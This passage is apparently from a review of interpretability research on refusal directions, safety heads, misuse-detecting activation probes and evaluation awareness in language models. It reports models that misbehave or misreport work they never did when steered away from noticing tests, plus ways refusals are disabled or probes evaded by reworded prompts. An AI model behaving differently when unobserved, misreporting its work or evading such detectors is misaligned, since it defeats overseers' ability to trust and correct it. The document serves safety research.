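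The eleven directions in Gemma were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to zero. Those for harmful content resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Although unrelated directions usually have a similarity close to zero, 0.5 could arise here without a common refusal component, because Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for the same harmless prompts in ten of the eleven categories. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then meet at 60 degrees, a similarity of exactly 0.5, even if the categories had nothing in common.

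The steering results are better evidence that the directions share something. Joad and colleagues used a balanced set of prompts, with each model originally refusing half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. When they strengthened any of the eleven directions in Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of both kinds. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way, but strengthening the direction for incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

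By this test, the label "refusal direction" fits nearly all eleven directions. But the test is poor at distinguishing them, because their differences disappear once a model refuses almost everything. The results of weakening the directions varied more, depending on the category and the model. When Joad and colleagues weakened the direction for harmful content, many refusals of other kinds remained. The part common to all the categories had a broader effect than most of the single directions, so refusal seems to have a shared component as well as others.

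The directions differed more consistently in how they made the model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human. The one for incomplete requests made it say briefly that it didn't understand, and the one for harmful content made it mention danger or the law.

SAE features offer a possible explanation. For each category, Joad and colleagues selected the features that were active more often when the model refused than when it answered. A small core appeared in all the categories, and many other features appeared in only one or a few, so the eleven directions could be different mixtures of shared and specific features. But the researchers used existing SAEs and didn't check whether this core reappears in SAEs trained with other seeds. Several features in the core also seemed to be about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities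 in another, much like the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the text.

### How the model says no

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured the effect on wording. They used Gemma 2 9B, which usually refuses both requests for harmful content and questions about its own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?" The directions for these two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart.

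With the direction for harmful content added, the model still refused more than 80% of the time when asked questions about itself. But words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same strength. The model now explained that it couldn't provide information that might hurt others, instead of introducing itself as an AI assistant. The label "refusal direction" is therefore incomplete, since the direction also affects the reason the model gives.

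In the reverse experiment, the model was given the direction for questions about itself, and its use of phrases like "as an AI" when refusing harmful requests rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe this effect as an order of magnitude smaller than the first, but by these figures the increase is about a third as large, and it is larger relative to the starting level. The two experiments use different word lists, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable.

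In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the direction for harmful content again changed the wording, raising harm-related phrases from 1.72 to 6.37 per 100 tokens, while the reverse experiment showed no clear effect. Each measurement used only ten prompts, and the list of harm-related phrases includes "I cannot provide", a common way to refuse any request. The change in Gemma's wording is convincing, but Khindkar and Povarova haven't tested other model families.

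### Refusal in other languages

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal directions transfer almost perfectly between languages. They tested 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai. Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that only one of them, Yoruba, clearly has few resources for language technology, and that transfer to Yoruba was limited. She extended the tests to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5 14B.

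The model refused nearly all harmful requests in English and about three quarters in Belarusian, but only about a tenth in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from English and Belarusian prompts affected refusals in most of the languages. Strengthening the English direction, for example, made the model refuse 99% of harmful requests in Belarusian and nearly 60% in Bashkir and Tajik.

The directions from Bashkir and Tajik prompts worked much less well. Ivanova weakened each direction and measured the change in refusals relative to their original number, since a language with few refusals leaves little room for change. By this measure, neither direction had the expected effect even in its own language. Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This is slightly too strong, because the Tajik direction had a considerable effect on refusals in Belarusian by the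 same measure.

The formula for d suggests a simple reason for these failures. If the model answers nearly all harmful requests in Bashkir, the two sets of prompts differ in harmfulness but hardly in whether the model refuses, so d can contain little related to refusal, even if it is labeled a refusal direction. The choice of layer may also have contributed, since the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova used but more similar to it in later layers.

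The study covers one model, and no native speakers of the three languages checked the machine translations. It still shows that "refusal direction" can be a good label in English but a poor one when researchers apply the same formula to another language.

### What refusal depends on in four models

The same kind of refusal direction can also depend on different information in different models. It could depend on whether a request is harmful, or on whether it is wrong in some broader sense. Reblitz-Richardson tried to separate these possibilities in four chat models. He represented moral content by combining three directions computed from datasets of moral stories, fables and everyday judgments. He computed a harm direction from pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless.

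In three of the models, he swapped only selected parts of the activations between paired requests and measured how much of a full swap's effect this reproduced. In GPT-OSS, he only compared directions.

| Model | What refusal depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Harm | Exchanging more moral content reproduced up to 66% of the effect on moral judgments, but only about 24% of the effect on refusal, no more than harm alone |
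| GPT-OSS 20B | Harm | The refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with other moral content |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad moral content | Moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, against 59% for harm alone |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unclear | Moral content reproduced 54%, against 38% for harm alone, with only 19 pairs |

The result for GPT-OSS is only a correlation. Even for OLMo-3, the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. The four models also differ in size, training data and training method, so nobody can yet say why Llama is the exception.

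In Llama, adding the harm direction at first seemed to reverse 23% of the model's moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the experiment at a fixed strength, with random directions of the same size as a control, and the harm direction reversed none of the judgments. The label "harm direction" therefore has causal support only in Qwen2.5 14B, where adding the direction reversed 33% of replies.

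### Do directions last longer than heads?

A difference of means can be very stable when researchers repeat the analysis on the same model. Reblitz-Richardson computed OLMo-3's refusal direction from 400 refused and 400 answered requests, and estimated its reliability at 0.99 by comparing random halves of the prompts. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found with resampled prompts varied much more. An average has no random starting point and no threshold at which a small change can add or remove a connection. SAE features lack this advantage, and many of them don't hold up when the analysis is repeated on the same model.

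Directions have much the same problem as heads and circuits when the kind of prompt changes. Different categories of refusal give different directions, and different languages may too. The directions still tend to have roughly the same effect, making the model refuse more often, just as the name movers kept copying names while the signals that guided them changed.

Further training can also change a direction. Reblitz-Richardson used the same method to compute OLMo-3's refusal direction from versions of the model before and after safety training. The two directions had a similarity of 0.155, about twice what matched random directions would give. The moral directions changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction transferred to its base model, so a low similarity may not rule out a related function.

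Researchers can't directly compare directions from separately trained models, because each model has its own coordinates and the same list of numbers would mean something different in each. As with heads, they have to run the procedure again and see whether the new direction has the same effects. None of these studies retrained a language model from another seed to see whether its refusal direction works in the same way. The stability that Bali and colleagues found in the residual stream doesn't answer this question either, since their measure ignores which way directions point.

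## What safety measures need from a label

A label can be too unstable for one purpose and good enough for another. Developers who freeze a model's "safety neurons" during further training are assuming that those neurons include everything that produces refusals. An alarm that monitors the model's activations only has to go off at the right times, whatever the activations mean. The table compares four safety measures that use named parts.

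| Measure | What the label must get right | Tests it must pass | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing a safety region during fine-tuning | Everything the behavior needs | Refusals survive fine-tuning better than with a random region of the same size frozen, including for harms not used to find the region | The same region in other models |
| Editing or steering a part | The effect of changing it | The effect appears on new prompts, random changes of equal size don't produce it, and other abilities survive. To remove an ability, no other route to it may remain | A role in the model's normal computation |
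| Reading activations to detect a state | Which inputs set off the detector | Few misses and false alarms on new kinds of input, checked again whenever the model changes | A causal role, a unique direction, transfer to other model families |
| Citing a named feature in a safety assessment | What the feature represents and how it affects behavior | Interventions with random controls on several datasets, checks against known cases, and tests on the released version | Being the only feature for the concept, unless the claim is that something is absent |

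None of these measures requires a label to fit every language model. A developer can find the parts again in each new model, as long as they also repeat the tests.

### Freezing a function, or spreading it

The usual evidence for a safety region is that the model stops refusing when the region is removed. This shows that refusal needs the region, but freezing the region protects refusal only if it includes every part that refusal needs. Suppose refusal takes two attention heads, one that detects a dangerous request and a later one that turns the detection into a refusal. Ablating the first head would stop the refusals, so that head would qualify as a safety head. Freezing it would achieve little if fine-tuning could still change the second head.

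Freezing a region may not preserve refusals, even if the region is complete. Freezing a head fixes its weights, but its output also depends on the residual stream it reads, which fine-tuning can change through any earlier layer. Later layers can also learn to cancel the head's output. A developer therefore has to fine-tune the model with the region frozen, count the refusals, and compare the count with the result of freezing a random region, because freezing any large part of a model limits how much fine-tuning can change it.

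Safety regions found with different datasets overlap little, so freezing only the parts found with one dataset leaves any that it misses unprotected. Freezing every part found with any of several datasets would miss fewer, but it would also leave the model with fewer weights to learn the new task.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), treat the concentration of safety in a small region as a weakness. If a few heads carry most of a model's ability to refuse, anything that disables those heads disables refusal. To find them, they gave each head the score

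score = |o · r| / ‖r‖

where o is the head's output at the last token of a harmful request and r is the refusal direction. They masked the highest-scoring heads for each of 50 requests and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful. In four Llama and Qwen chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, masking a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common.

In one example, "a few" meant 50 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads, the number masked when the model began to give harmful answers. Masking about 200 made the models' answers very short or incoherent. The heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found safety heads mainly in early ones. The difference may arise because this score, like Yin and colleagues' probe, misses indirect effects. The score also ignores the sign, so a head that works against refusal can score as high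 as one that supports it.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to spread the function over more heads:

1. They collected each model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions, and to a set of harmless ones.
2. While training on the harmful instructions, they switched off each head at random with a probability of 0.5. They doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same.
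3. While training on the harmless instructions, they left all the heads on, to preserve the model's other abilities. These examples had a weight of 0.8 in the training objective, against 0.2 for the harmful ones.

Because the heads available for refusing kept changing, the model couldn't rely on any small group of them. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers masked more heads.

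On four sets of prompts designed to get around refusals, the original models gave harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time. After the training, the rate was at most 4% in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt set, and 8% and 21% in the other two, both with Qwen2. No score on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. Refusals of harmless but alarming requests changed by less than 2.5 points, so the models hadn't simply started to refuse everything.

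These comparisons are with the original models, which had not received the extra training on harmful instructions. Showing that the spreading caused the improvement would require a comparison with models fine-tuned on the same examples with all heads switched on. The masking result could also have another explanation, because the harm would rise more slowly if the score had become worse at picking out the important heads.

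If the method works as intended, it makes "safety head" a less useful label, because no small group of heads would perform the safety function alone, and freezing such a group would protect less of it. Developers may have to choose between a safety mechanism that is easy to locate and one that is hard to disable.

### Changing a named part

To make a model refuse more often, a developer needs only one intervention that works. The intervention can even work through a route that the model never uses by itself, like the dormant route in the three-unit network.

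Removing an ability is harder because the edit must disable every route to it. A label can describe one route accurately while backup components preserve the ability. A test of the edit should therefore include other wordings, languages and answer formats. It should also include some retraining, because a damaged mechanism can recover quickly, as the IOI circuit did in experiments by Chhabra and colleagues.

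### Detectors in production

Activation probes show that a label can be useful for safety without any claim about mechanism. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one middle layer. Running them takes very little extra compute, because the model computes those activations anyway. The results informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

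The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on inputs that differed from the training data in several ways. Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. If the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 in a prompt of 40 tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1, nearly the same as it would be without the request.

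Using the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the alarm threshold and these errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 40 tokens will almost never set off the alarm, but one of 900,000 tokens will do so 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

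| Detector | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the request | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

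The label "cyber misuse" fitted the averaging probes' output on short prompts but failed almost completely on long prompts, although the model and the layer were the same. Tests on short prompts alone would have given little reason to distrust the probes.

The window probe still missed 26% of conversations that became harmful gradually and 42% of harmful requests that another model had reworded to hide their purpose. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much against people who adapt to the detector. They suggest having a language model judge only the requests where the probe is uncertain. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

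They trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. A stability test would check whether different seeds give the same direction, but they didn't need this because they needed only one good detector. Choosing the seed reduced the overall error much less than choosing the probe type, but individual seeds could differ substantially, so a published probe design doesn't guarantee a good probe.

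*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes linear probes that detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On a fixed set of prompts designed to get past safeguards, the probes were about as robust as separate language models trained as classifiers. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

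The probes performed worse when they read fewer layers, so the useful information is spread over the network. A name like "the harm layer" would therefore be misleading, even though the probes work. Because the set of prompts was fixed, the results don't show how well the probes would detect harm in prompts written to evade them.

Neither detector has to work in another company's model, or even in the developer's next one. Kramár and colleagues also tried their probe designs on other models and subjects, which tests whether the designs work again when new probes are trained. Each trained probe is fitted to one model's coordinates, so a new model needs a new probe and new tests.

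### Does the model know it is being tested?

Experts can label examples of harmful requests and count a detector's mistakes. But safety assessments increasingly refer to states for which nobody has labeled examples, such as evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it will act in real use.

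Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains one of the most detailed feature-level studies of this. Researchers selected ten sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", "Fantasy / fiction" and "Living in a simulation or dream". During training, four of these features had become more active on tests of misbehavior. The researchers added four difference vectors from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real scenario. They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions.

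The main test used 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the directions made these remarks less common. Steering against some of them also led the model to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features at the same strength as the selected ones reduced the remarks less and produced no misbehavior.

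Anthropic repeated the experiment on other inputs and on an earlier version of the model:

- In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehavior rose from zero to a few percent, which is one or a few cases.
- In scenarios about financial crime, it stayed at zero.
- In longer simulated conversations based on 50 instructions, at least two directions increased several kinds of concerning behavior, with the strongest effects well above those of random features.
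- In the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, misbehavior rose more than in the final one.

This is better validation than most labels in the research literature have received. It is good evidence that some of these directions affect behavior in tests, and that the effect depends on the scenario. The random control is less informative for the four difference vectors, because Anthropic matched the control's strength to that of the features, and the difference vectors varied in length.

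It is less certain what the directions represent. "Fake or suspicious content" describes the text that activates a feature, and linking that feature to awareness of being tested requires a further inference. Steering against it might make the model less suspicious in general, including of harmful instructions, whether or not the model recognizes a test. This would fit the longer conversations, where the model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic also mentions that a direction might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behavior, and that the steering might damage the model's reasoning.

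### From one model's assessment to the next

Anthropic has continued to examine internal states in later models, but the labels have not simply carried over. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of that model from late in its training. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A new autoencoder has new features, which need their own labels and tests.

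More recent assessments use text instead of a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in text and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. They nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. They checked their case studies from the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 with other methods, including changes to the prompts.

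Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, by this method, the model recognized a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The difference shows that the method doesn't find evaluation awareness everywhere. It doesn't fully establish the label, because benchmark problems also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, and a description could reflect that alone.

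Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an automated investigator that compares these descriptions with what the model wrote. In one case, the model reported the results of simulations it had supposedly run, while the descriptions contained the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The model had no tool for running code, so this description can be checked. In another case, the descriptions presented a long conversation with a lonely user as a graded exercise, which can't be checked in this way.

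All the activations in this analysis came from an early version of the model, not the released one. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so the analysis can help identify kinds of behavior to look for but not measure how common they are. People reviewed the groups of findings and the flagged behaviors.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from the automated behavioral tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 received a high score for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score is supposed to mean that awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were an attempt to measure this effect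 on behavior.

Comparing models requires more of a label than assessing one model does. Suppose that half the transcripts from both models involve such awareness, and that the method detects 70% of these cases in Mythos 5.1 and 85% in Mythos 5.2. The reported rates would be 35% and about 43%, even though only the method's sensitivity differed. To interpret the increase, we would have to know how well the method works in each model.

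These uncertainties affect the overall case for a model's safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment to argue that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A feature used to support a claim that a state is absent must rarely be inactive when the state is present, as well as usually being right when it is active.

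### Should labels be auditable?

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field needs a shared way to check such claims. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. Someone deciding whether to use the network in medicine could not have known which study to trust.

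Their proposal has three parts:

- A public platform would collect replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into a paper, and researchers could add to them at any time.
- The community would turn what it learns there into guidelines, which would remain open to revision.
- A tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and would warn people who follow the claim if one of these failed.

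Balogh's withdrawn Bloom filter label shows how the tracking system could work. Once the fixed-length experiment was public, the system would attach a warning to any later study that had relied on head 3.0 being a Bloom filter.

As initial checks, Lan and colleagues recommend following probes with interventions, using several sets of prompts for patching, and testing steering on varied benchmarks. For sparse autoencoder features, they recommend measuring how often a feature fails to respond to its concept, since another feature can respond in some of those cases instead. They also recommend trying every method on a baseline such as a random model. These checks match many of the failures in earlier sections, but they are still general and don't specify, for example, how many sets of prompts are enough.

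The guidelines are not meant to become a checklist that certifies a result as correct. The platform has no users yet, and exhaustive checks on the largest models could cost too much. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) raises the related problem of access. It compares what laws assume about safety checks with what outside verifiers can establish, and supports pilot projects that use evidence from inside models, within clear limits.

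*Balancing Rigor and Utility* discusses a proposal from Google DeepMind's interpretability team to judge methods by how well they do on practical safety tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. On this view, a label can be useful even if it covers only part of a mechanism and fits only one model. The Gemini probes support this view, because researchers can measure how many harmful requests a probe misses without knowing why it works.

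Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define what "works" means and check whether the benchmark resembles real use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which mostly supports the practical approach, raises a similar question about how researchers would notice that a practical task had stopped tracking the safety goal it was supposed to stand for. The failure of the averaging probes on long prompts is a simple example, which the researchers noticed only because they had built a test for it.

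The practical approach is weakest where nobody can observe the outcome of interest. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* cites the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a success because steering turned a suspicious misbehavior rate of 0% into a more believable 8%. But this result is useful only if the label is right, meaning that the steering removed the model's awareness of the test and changed little else. If the steering also made the model more compliant or worse at reasoning, the true rate could still be close to zero.
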